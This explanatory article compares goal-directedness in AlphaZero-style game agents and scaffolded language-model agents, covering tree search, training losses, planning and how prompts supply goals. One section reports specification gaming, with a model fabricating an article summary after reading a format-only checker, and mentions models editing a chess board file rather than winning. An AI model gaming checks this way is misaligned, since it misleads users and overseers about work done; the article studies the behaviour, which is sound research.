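# Goal-directedness in game-playing reinforcement learning agents and in language-model agents

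## The two kinds of system and the meaning of goal-directedness

A system is goal-directed to the degree that its behaviour works towards some outcome. Psychologists apply the idea to people and animals, and AI researchers apply it to programs that act. They do so partly to explain the programs' behaviour and partly because a program that competently pursues the wrong outcome can do harm.

A game agent is a system that learned, largely by trial and error, to win one game or a small family of games. The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind: AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go), MuZero (the same board games and Atari video games) and AlphaStar (the real-time strategy game StarCraft II). A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, running inside a program that gives it a task, carries out its actions and returns the results.

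### One game, two players

In a chess game between an AlphaZero-type agent and a language model instructed to "win this game", only the language model is told to win. The game agent receives the board position as numbers and outputs a move, which is all it does.

A language model needs some way to interact with the board. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, built a program that offers the model three actions on each turn: fetch the current board, fetch the list of legal moves, or make a move. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, wrote a program that supplies the position and the moves so far as text, but not the list of legal moves. A model that fails four times in a row to produce a valid move loses the game.

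The game agent plays chess much better than the language models do. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the Computer Chess Rating Lists rated Leela Chess Zero, an open-source implementation of AlphaZero's method, at 3444 in April 2026. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, with newer networks, has beaten Stockfish, the perennial champion among chess programs, in several online tournaments. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimates ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro on the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games. The Lichess scale differs from that of the Computer Chess Rating Lists, but no sensible conversion would close the gap.

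### How each of them learned

Reinforcement learning, the method behind game agents, describes a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, which is the number the learner receives after acting. Many versions add a discount factor, γ, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action taken.

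Chess against a fixed opponent fits this description. The state is the position, together with details such as castling rights. An action is a legal move, and the next state is the position after the opponent's reply. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. An episode is one complete game, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which in chess equals the final reward.

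A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The value of a state is the system's expected return from that state. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and an agent wins 60% of the games it plays from some position, draws 30% and loses 10%, the value of that position is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. In self-play, which was AlphaZero's only source of games, the system plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

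A language model's training begins with pretraining, which adjusts a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, some of it about chess. Post-training is whatever the developers do afterwards to make that predictor useful, such as showing it good answers or rewarding answers that people or checking programs approve. The prompt is the text that the finished model receives when someone uses it. The scaffold is the program around the model, which supplies prompts, runs tool calls, keeps the model's memory and decides when to stop. The three-action program in *LLM CHESS* is a small scaffold. The language model also has a policy in the sense above, because it assigns probabilities to the next piece of text and, since the scaffold turns that text into chess moves, to the moves as well.

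Some game-playing agents search ahead and others don't, and current language models learn from reward as well as from text, so the contrast is not simply between reward-trained planners and text-trained imitators. AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations before it moves, whereas AlphaStar's network maps observations directly to actions without any tree search. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model had earned rewards on a mix of problems that included mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. These rewards were mostly for things other than winning at chess, which is what the game agent was rewarded for.

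### Three things called a goal

People who say that a system "has the goal of winning" may mean any of three things. The training objective is the quantity the network is trained to increase or reduce. The instructed goal is the aim stated in a prompt or task description. The learned goal is the aim that best explains what the trained system does, including in situations unlike those it was trained on.

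The game agent has a training objective, the expected result of the game, but no instructed goal. Its learned goal is whatever training produced. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. In its example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would earn the same reward in that maze, so only a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors would show which goal the agent had learned.

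Training on chess can also leave an agent's goal ambiguous. Suppose an agent practised only against weak opponents, against whom the side that captures more pieces nearly always wins. "Win" and "capture pieces" would then earn almost the same return, and the difference would show only when a strong opponent offered its queen as a trap. Self-play removes this ambiguity, because a copy of the agent soon learns to exploit greedy captures. Other ambiguities remain. If every win earns a reward of 1, an agent in a won position loses no reward by taking 120 moves to win instead of 20. Training on ordinary chess also doesn't determine what the agent would do in the variant where the player who gets rid of all their pieces wins.

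With the language-model agent, the mismatch starts earlier, because predicting text and solving coding problems have little to do with this particular game. The agent's goal therefore has to come from the instruction, and its three words leave a lot open. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues faced this problem with poker. They explicitly instruct the model to maximise its expected winnings, because it could otherwise reasonably protect its bankroll or play to entertain. A poker program trained on chip counts needs no such instruction.

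A clear instruction does not guarantee that a model has learned the matching goal. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, a model had to complete a set of written tasks, one of which arrived as an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking code, found that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. This is specification gaming, which is behaviour that scores well although neither the developer nor the user intended it. In all four pairs of models, the version with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed the tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The researchers built these tasks to be gameable, so the figures are better evidence that this training increases gaming than of how often gaming happens in ordinary use.

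The chess equivalent would be to edit the file that stores the position instead of winning over the board. Bondarenko and colleagues reported specification gaming in a toy chess setting in 2025. It is debatable whether editing the file counts as abandoning the instructed goal. On one reading of "win this game", a model that rewrites the board has done as it was told, and the fault is a mismatch between the wording of the instruction and what the person meant.

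### Ascribing a goal and finding one

Defining a learned goal as the aim that best explains behaviour relies on a philosophical position whose classic statement, Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), uses the example of a chess computer. Dennett asked how a human opponent might predict the computer's next move. The opponent could take what Dennett called the physical stance and trace causes through the hardware, but this is hopeless in practice. The opponent could instead take the design stance, following the program's instructions and assuming no breakdowns. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

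The remaining option is to ask which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess, the rules and the information the machine has. This is the intentional stance. We ascribe to the machine a desire to win and beliefs about the board, and this is justified because the resulting predictions are right often enough to be useful. The calculation is the same whether or not the machine "really" has desires. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a formal measure on the same idea.

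A weaker player who takes the intentional stance toward a modern game agent cannot work out its best move, a limit Dennett foresaw, but can predict with great confidence how the game will end. Assuming that a language-model agent is trying to win also predicts a good deal, but sometimes fails in a way that assuming a different goal would not fix. In games against an opponent that moved at random, Kolasani and colleagues found that models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by breaking the protocol, for instance by repeatedly choosing invalid actions, while reasoning models did so in 24.4%. Newer models play far better than these 2025 models, but the design stance is still more useful for predicting failures of this kind, which here means treating the model as a text generator whose output no longer matches the board.

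On a rival view, good predictions are not enough, and the system must also contain a representation of the goal that influences its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues hold a version of this view. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. Their contrasting example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in but pursues no goal, and the optimiser in that case is the person who designed it.

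Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discussed a chess program about which the two views disagree. Dennett had reported a programmer's complaint that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, but nothing in the program stated any such aim. Cummins described two ways this could happen. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only when no other piece has an acceptable move. If its scoring also rewards aggression, few opening moves will be aggressive enough to be acceptable, so the queen comes out. Alternatively, the program may fight for the centre so clumsily that good opponents can force its queen into the open, in which case the opponent, if anyone, has the goal of bringing the queen out early. Cummins concluded that executing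 a rule is different from representing it, and resisted saying that such a program believes anything about early queen moves.

The language-model agent's goal is represented explicitly, in plain English in its prompt. However, Cummins also held that a system can know a rule without being able to execute it, so the goal's presence in the prompt does not establish that it guides the agent's moves. The game-playing agent contains no sentence about winning, but it estimates how well a position is likely to turn out and uses that estimate to choose its moves.

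Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with inferring goals from either behavior or a network's internals. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese optimally. Goals can also be described at different levels of detail. An agent that always wins within forty moves fits "win" and "win within forty moves" equally well, and looking inside the network does not settle which goal it has, because the investigator must still choose which one to look for. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well a formal model fits the system.

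Dennett could accept most of that, since he called the choice of stance pragmatic from the start. Even if the conclusion is right, whether a candidate goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact once someone has specified the goal and a range of situations.

There is still a practical reason to examine a system's internals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with quite different internal goals could behave well whenever good behaviour served them. In one of their experiments, a language-model agent had to reach a marked square on a grid, and in 17% of runs it picked up a key that opened nothing. It may have learned to treat keys as worth having, or it may have misjudged the route. We cannot tell which from its moves alone.

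### Trying hard, playing well and being an agent

A system's aim can be hard to infer from its behaviour, because behaviour also reflects capability. Capability is what a system can achieve when it makes full use of its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal. By this definition, an agent that plays a game poorly is still fully goal-directed if it uses all the resources and capabilities it has to try to win.

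In the experiments, models stacked virtual blocks whose heights they could learn only through noisy measurements. Models that could estimate a height well when that was the whole task often took too few measurements when the estimate was only the first step in building a tower, so they did not fully use an ability they had. The tests took place in March and April 2025 on models that newer ones have since overtaken, but the distinction between having an ability and using it fully applies directly to chess. If two language models are told to win, the weaker may examine every capture and still lose, while the stronger may play the first plausible move, miss a mate it could have found, and still win. Ranking them by results would correctly identify the stronger model but would be misleading as a measure of effort.

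Agenticness, the degree to which a system is an agent, is broader still and includes goal-directedness as one component. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science and identified four properties: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (having an effect on the environment), goal complexity, and generality. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, also treat agenticness as a matter of degree. They note that the traditional definition of an agent as something that perceives its environment and acts on it would include a thermostat. The features they list as making a system more agentic include complex environments, instructions in ordinary language, little supervision, and the use of tools.

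The language-model agent rates higher on many of these features even if it plays badly. With the right tools in its scaffold, it can annotate the moves after the game, look up the opening and email the score to a friend, whereas the game agent can only start another game. This is a large difference in generality, but it does not show which agent was more firmly directed at checkmate during the game.

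## How AlphaZero plans, and how much the planning contributes

AlphaZero chooses each move by combining a neural network with a tree search. It descends from AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. AlphaGo first learned from the moves of human experts, and it judged positions partly by playing them out quickly to the end. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used neither human games nor quick playouts. It began with random moves, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

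In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi and named the result AlphaZero. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

### How the search picks a move

The network takes a position as input and outputs a policy over the legal moves and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of the position's value for the player whose turn it is. AlphaZero uses search to check the policy's suggestions, although it could play the most probable move without searching. It has the exact rules of the game, so it can work out which position follows from any move. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains that MuZero instead predicts the consequences with a learned network.

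The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and moves as its branches. For each move it stores the network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions the move has led to so far. It then runs many simulations, each of which has four steps:

1. Select: starting at the root, follow the move with the highest selection score, and repeat until reaching a position that is not yet in the tree.
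2. Expand: add that position to the tree, with a branch for every legal move.
3. Evaluate: run the network once on the new position to get a probability for each of those moves and a value for the position. If the game is over there, use the actual result as the value.
4. Back up: return along the path, adding one to the N of each move and averaging the new value into its Q. The sign changes at every level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

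The selection score of a move a in position s is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(total visits to all moves in s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets how much the bonus counts. Suppose that c is 1.5 and that the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves. The square root of 100 is 10, so the scores are:

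| Move | Q | P | N | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.30 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.30 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.07 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.20 | 10 | 1.5 × 0.20 × 10 / 11 ≈ 0.27 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 30 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 31 ≈ 0.24 | 0.74 |

The next simulation explores B, although A has the highest value so far and the network's first choice was C. If that simulation returns a value of 0.48, B's average stays the same, but the extra visit shrinks B's bonus to 0.25, so the search tries C next. If it returns 0.70, B's average rises to 0.50 and the search tries B again.

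After the simulations, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which in the example is A, with 60. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because a move with only a few visits may have a high average by luck. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move and chose moves at random in proportion to their visits. It also added noise to the probabilities at the root, so that it sometimes tried moves to which the network had given low probabilities.

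Stockfish 8 examined about 70 million chess positions a second, compared with 80,000 for AlphaZero. The two programs also combine their evaluations differently. Stockfish 8 uses minimax search, which assumes that each side always picks its best move, while AlphaZero averages the evaluations. The average includes replies that a good opponent would never play, but AlphaZero's selection rule sends most visits to the strongest replies, so those replies come to carry the most weight. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that averaging also helps the network's errors cancel out, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the root.

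### How the search retrains the network

For every position in a self-play game, AlphaZero records the share of visits each move received, π, and the final result, z (1, 0 or −1). Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²,

where v and p are the network's value and policy, the sum runs over the moves, and k is a small constant. The last term merely discourages large weights.

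The squared term trains the value network to predict results. If v is 0.5, the squared error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 after a win and (−1 − 0.5)² = 2.25 after a loss. The average result is the prediction with the smallest average squared error, so training moves v towards the expected return from the position.

The middle term trains the policy to imitate the search. In the example above, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50, but the search gave them 60%, 10% and 30% of its visits. Training therefore raises the probability of A and lowers the other two. In similar positions later, the search starts by favouring moves like A and can use its simulations to look for even better ones. *Finding the Time to Think* calls this general method expert iteration, in which search produces a better policy than the network's own and the network learns to copy it.

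The cycle stops improving the policy if the search finds nothing new. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which is about training such systems on a small budget, warns that searches that use little compute may mostly repeat the network's initial preference, producing many positions but little for the policy to learn.

### Where the goal enters

The loss measures how well the network predicts results and imitates the search. It has no term for winning, and a network could do both tasks well without favouring either player. The preference for winning appears when the search selects moves with high Q, and a high Q indicates a likely win only because z was 1 for a win. If the programmers had scored losses as 1 and wins as −1, the same code would have produced an agent that tried to get itself checkmated. The training loop as a whole raises the expected result by improving predictions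 and then choosing the moves that lead to the best predicted outcome.

Stockfish 8's developers built many intermediate aims into its evaluation by writing features for material, pawn structure, king safety and much else, and giving each one a weight. AlphaZero had none of these features, so if it protected its king, it did so because its training games linked exposed kings with defeat. AlphaGo Zero's play changed during training. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues write that after three hours it greedily captured stones, "much like a human beginner". After 19 hours it showed a grasp of influence and territory, and after 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. The reward was the same throughout, but capturing stones probably stopped predicting victory once the opponent improved.

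AlphaGo Zero's reward depends only on the result, so a larger margin of victory adds nothing to it. Suppose that one move wins by half a point with 95% probability and another wins by 20 points with 90% probability. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, their values are 0.90 and 0.80, so AlphaGo Zero should choose the half-point win. The published self-play game from 70 hours into training did end in a half-point win, but this is weak evidence that AlphaGo Zero ignores the margin, since two equal players will often finish close together.

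AlphaZero values a certain draw at 0, the same as an even chance of winning or losing. A human who needs a win to take a tournament would gamble, but AlphaZero's values reflect only the result of the current game.

AlphaZero also earns nothing extra for winning quickly. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem this can cause in a different kind of chess player. The researchers trained networks to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after each move, and labelled every forced mate as 100%. In one game, the smallest network could have mated in three moves but chose a move that mated in five. Since it had no record of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them, and networks of this kind sometimes drew or even lost from overwhelming positions. The researchers had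 to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such cases. The network was choosing among moves that its training had scored as equally good, though a spectator might conclude that it had stopped trying to win. AlphaZero is less prone to this problem because its search can find the mate itself, and because its training counted games that went on too long as draws.

AlphaZero resigns because of a rule its developers added, not because of its learned goal. The rule ends the game when the estimated chance of winning falls to 5%. An agent that maximised its expected result would play on, since it might still save a lost position and resigning gains nothing.

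### The same network with and without search

The most direct way to measure what search contributes is to switch it off. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero. They entered both the full program, with five seconds a move, and the bare network, which played its most probable move, in a tournament. The full program's Elo rating was 5,185 and the bare network's was 3,055. On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75% of games. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means that the bare network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The bare network was still nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144 with search.

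Ruoss and colleagues made the same comparison in chess. Their "value only" players try each legal move and choose the one that leaves the opponent worst off, so they look one move ahead.

| Network | Policy only | Value only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

With 400 simulations, AlphaZero gains almost 700 points over its policy alone, enough to score about 98% against it. On 10,000 chess puzzles, its accuracy rises from 56.1% to 95.6%. Leela's better network gains less, but still more than 550 points.

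Ruoss and colleagues tested whether strong chess requires search at the moment of play, as these figures might suggest. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, then trained a 270-million-parameter network on the resulting 15 billion evaluations. The network chooses a move by estimating the value of each legal one, without searching a tree. It reached a rating of 2299 in the same tournament and solved 95.4% of the puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with search. Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

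Later networks have improved on these results. *Chessformer* describes one trained on Leela's self-play games, in which Leela searched 600 positions per move. Its policy alone rates 2374, and looking one move ahead raises this to 2466, almost exactly the rating of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. The match is approximate because the 2466 and AlphaZero's rating come from separate tournaments, whose scales are linked only by giving Ruoss and colleagues' network the same rating in both.

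*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board, and then varied how much they searched during play. On a 9×9 board, an agent trained with ten times more computation needed about fifteen times less computation during play to reach the same strength, down to a search of a single node. Programs can play 9×9 Hex perfectly because the board is so small, so the trade-off may be less favourable in chess. In every one of these cases, a strong player without search still depended on searches already run on its training positions.

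### Search as a teacher

MuZero uses search to produce the move probabilities that its network learns to copy, to choose the moves that generate training experience, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero that used full search for only some of these purposes and tested them on eight tasks, including Atari games, 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the control of simulated bodies. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0% and the complete MuZero scores 100%.

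| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of look-ahead, for learning only) | 46.7% |
| Producing moves to copy | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training. In most tasks, an agent that had trained with search performed almost as well when it stopped searching. The exceptions were Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, and Go. Deep search was often unnecessary even for training, and search trees only two moves deep gave reasonable results in Go and Sokoban.

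More search could also hurt performance. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 after training, the median score fell 4.7 percentage points below the baseline. An exhaustive search that ignored the policy performed very badly, even with a perfect simulator of the task, because the value network tended to misjudge positions that followed from moves the agent rarely played. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that picking action sequences at random can fail with high probability over long horizons even if the model and the values are perfect, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. In its experiments, adding a planner to one agent lowered the agent's scores, although its model was more accurate than that of another agent that benefits from planning.

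Hamrick and colleagues tested whether planning helps agents cope with unfamiliar mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then moved them to new ones. Search with the exact simulator helped somewhat, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained on the new mazes. A planner with an exact model still needs a way to evaluate positions, and these agents had learned theirs from the old mazes.

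A network may also fail to learn much of what its search found. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaZero agents on Go and on Gomoku, a game won by getting five stones in a row. During training, a hand-written module steered some agents' searches towards urgent moves, such as blocking a row that was about to become five. The researchers then removed the module and tested all the agents, still searching with 32 simulations a move, on positions that required a defensive move. In Gomoku, agents trained with the module defended correctly 26.3% of the time, against 13.8% for those trained without it. In Go the figures were 33.8% and 0.6%.

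The agents kept some of the skill when the module was switched off, but most of it still depended on the module. Switching it back on restored correct defence to nearly 100%, which its design almost guaranteed. What the agents had learned helped mainly on familiar patterns, adding 17.3 percentage points there and 1.3 on new ones. Li and colleagues used small networks and only 40 rounds of training, so a system like Leela may well learn a larger share of the skill.

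### Does a network that has absorbed search still plan?

How AlphaZero plans, and how much planning contributes, depends on what counts as planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several possible plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. AlphaZero's tree search clearly fits this definition of search. A network that outputs one move after a single pass does not visibly do any of this, though it might do something similar internally.

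*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) offers more neutral terms. An iterative method works out an answer afresh for each situation, while an amortised method learns a general mapping from situations to answers and then applies it. In these terms, AlphaZero's tree search is iterative and its policy network is amortised. Someone who has learned the multiplication table has amortised the addition, and few would describe recalling that 7 × 8 = 56 as adding seven eights. However, a network with many layers could carry out a short calculation internally, so a program that uses the network as an amortised method may still rely on iterative computation inside it.

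If a network only approximates the results of search, its accuracy should drop as the required look-ahead grows. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, tested this with the policy of the *Chessformer* network, which solved 99.9% of puzzles with mate in one, 98.8% with mate in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Part of the drop occurs because the network must find a winning move at every turn, so a longer mate gives it more chances to go wrong. This doesn't explain the whole drop. If finishing a mate after a correct first move is about as hard as solving an ordinary mate that is one move shorter, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75% of the time, compared with about 94% for a mate in three.

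We would expect this pattern from a fixed amount of computation, but it does not show what the network computes. The network could be running a short internal search that cannot reach the end of long combinations, or using a large store of tactical patterns that covers long combinations less well than short ones. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same, puzzle accuracy rose unevenly from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with sixteen, then stopped improving. They note that extra layers could allow more steps of an internal procedure. The result is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it.

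A better behavioural test is to give the network more time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a Sokoban agent that has no separate search program but can run its network for extra steps before moving. In the test levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent will need later, and the agent failed every level when it had to act immediately. If it searches internally, extra steps should help, and levels with longer corridors should require more of them. Standard chess networks cannot be tested this way because they pass every position through the same number of layers. Studies of their internals have found signs of look-ahead, but also cases where the network's final choice does not follow it (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025).

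### What a rating can establish

A rating measures how often a player wins against a particular set of opponents. If two players use the same network but only one searches, the difference in their ratings measures how much search contributes during play, but not how much it contributed to the network's training.

The skill of a network that plays without search can be uncertain. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that people may resign lost games that the network might fail to win, that the two groups seldom play each other, and that programs may punish its tactical mistakes more severely. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network playing without search won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues use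 the same network but avoid the word "grandmaster", because nobody has tested such networks in the slow games needed to settle the claim.

Miłosz and colleagues also found that a network can get better at tactics while getting worse at winning games. They trained one copy of the network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest gain in the study, but its rating fell by 258 points and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original.

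Above all, a rating does not show whether a player works out how to win or has learned which moves usually win, because both kinds of player make the same moves under the normal rules. They would play differently if the goal changed. Suppose someone edited AlphaZero's rules so that delivering checkmate counted as a loss, but did not retrain its network. The search would immediately start to avoid delivering checkmate wherever it could reach the end of the game, because the rules score finished games. Earlier in the game, it would still head for positions that used to win, because the value network would still score positions by the old goal. The policy network playing alone would keep delivering checkmate until someone retrained it.

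## How a scaffold gives a language model a goal

Changing "win" to "lose" in a language-model agent's prompt gives it a new aim from the next move, whereas making AlphaZero play for a loss from the first move would require retraining its network. The prompt matters this much because a language model receives a text, produces a continuation and then does nothing until the next call, and its weights don't change during the game. An agent can pursue a win for sixty moves only because its scaffold keeps calling the model and includes the aim, in some form, in the text each time.

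### One run, step by step

For example, a model might play Black in a simple scaffold with the same three actions as Kolasani and colleagues' scaffold. The scaffold starts with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that here lists the actions and the format for each. The task, "Win this game," comes next. Together they form the first context, which is all the text the model receives when the scaffold calls it.

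White opens by moving the king's pawn two squares. The model's first output might be two sentences of reasoning and a request for the board. A parser, which is a few lines of ordinary code, finds the request and ignores the reasoning. The scaffold fetches the board and adds it to the context along with the model's output. On the second call, the model outputs a request for the legal moves, and the scaffold returns a list of twenty. On the third, it outputs a move, and the scaffold updates the board, gets White's reply and continues.

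By move forty the context may be too long for the model, so the scaffold deletes old text or replaces it with a summary. The run ends with checkmate, a draw or a limit. *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which publishes results from a scaffold of this kind, sets the limit at 200 moves. As pseudocode, with the places where the goal appears marked:

```
context = system prompt + task               # GOAL stated: "Win this game"
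repeat:
    output = model(context)                  # GOAL may reappear in the reasoning
    action = parse(output)
    if there is no action:
        reply = "Continue and make a move"   # GOAL restated in part
    else if the action is invalid:
        reply = error message                # GOAL restated if the task is repeated
    else:
        reply = carry_out(action)            # board, legal moves or White's reply
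    context = context + output + reply
    if context is too long:
        context = system prompt + task       # GOAL repeated word for word
                  + summary(context)         # GOAL perhaps reworded
until the game ends or the run hits a limit
```

A person writes the task, but the model writes the reasoning and, in many scaffolds, the summary. After a few hours, an agent may be working largely from its own paraphrase of the task. If a summary turns "win this game" into "hold on to the extra pawn", the agent's later moves may follow the summary instead of the original task, which is one way goal drift can begin. The loop above reduces this danger by copying the original task next to each summary, whereas a scaffold that only deleted the oldest text would delete the task first.

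Restating a goal can also change it. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives a model one position and instructs it to "determine the best next move for the player whose turn it is." The scaffold shows the model how much remains of its budget of a million output tokens (pieces of words), and prompts it to continue if it stops without submitting a move. If the budget runs out, the scaffold prompts the model to submit the best move immediately, at its lowest reasoning effort. Submitting a move immediately then takes priority over finding the best one.

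### What the scaffold supplies and what the model supplies

| | Language-model agent | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Aim during play | Instruction in the prompt | Values learned from game results |
| Choice of action | Model | Network and search program |
| Legality of moves | Scaffold checks moves, and may list the legal ones | Search program generates only legal moves |
| Memory of the game | Context, notes and summaries | Position, given afresh at each move |
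| Calling the network again, and stopping | Scaffold | Search and game programs |

The scaffold's instruction would have little effect without post-training. A model with only pretraining might continue "Win this game" with another line of a coach's team talk, since that text could plausibly come next. Post-training, which increasingly includes reinforcement learning, makes the model treat the sentence as a request, so it tends to act on the goal the scaffold supplies.

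AlphaZero also depends on a program around its network, a search that compares outcomes and picks the move. The chess scaffold above makes no such comparison, and it would send the model a request to lose in the same way as a request to win.

Some scaffolds do not even specify what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games run by ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on novel problems. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that at each step the agent receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the agent sees which level it is on, but not its score or how the scoring works. To make progress, the model has to work out its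 goal from the grid and the level number.

The best agents now do this almost perfectly, so a language-model agent can form a specific goal that nobody wrote down, though still within a task that somebody set. AlphaZero has no comparable step, because its designers fixed what counts as a win before training began.

### From ReAct to runs of several hours

The loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result became a standard design after *ReAct* (2022). Earlier work had mostly used language models to predict actions, without having them reason about the overall goal or keep a working memory. *ReAct* prompted the model to write out reasoning between actions. On question answering and fact checking, with access to Wikipedia, this method beat a version that only produced actions. It was competitive with a model that reasoned without looking anything up, and combining the two methods worked best.

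Whether the interleaved reasoning caused the improvement is less clear. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested the method on AlfWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Performance depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and changes as small as swapping in synonyms could reduce it.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about more elaborate scaffolds in 2024. They tested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, reflected on their mistakes or explored alternative solutions. The baseline tried again whenever its code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness each time. The best agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, and one of the three cost over 50 times as much as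 the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues noted that planning and reflection might matter more on harder problems.

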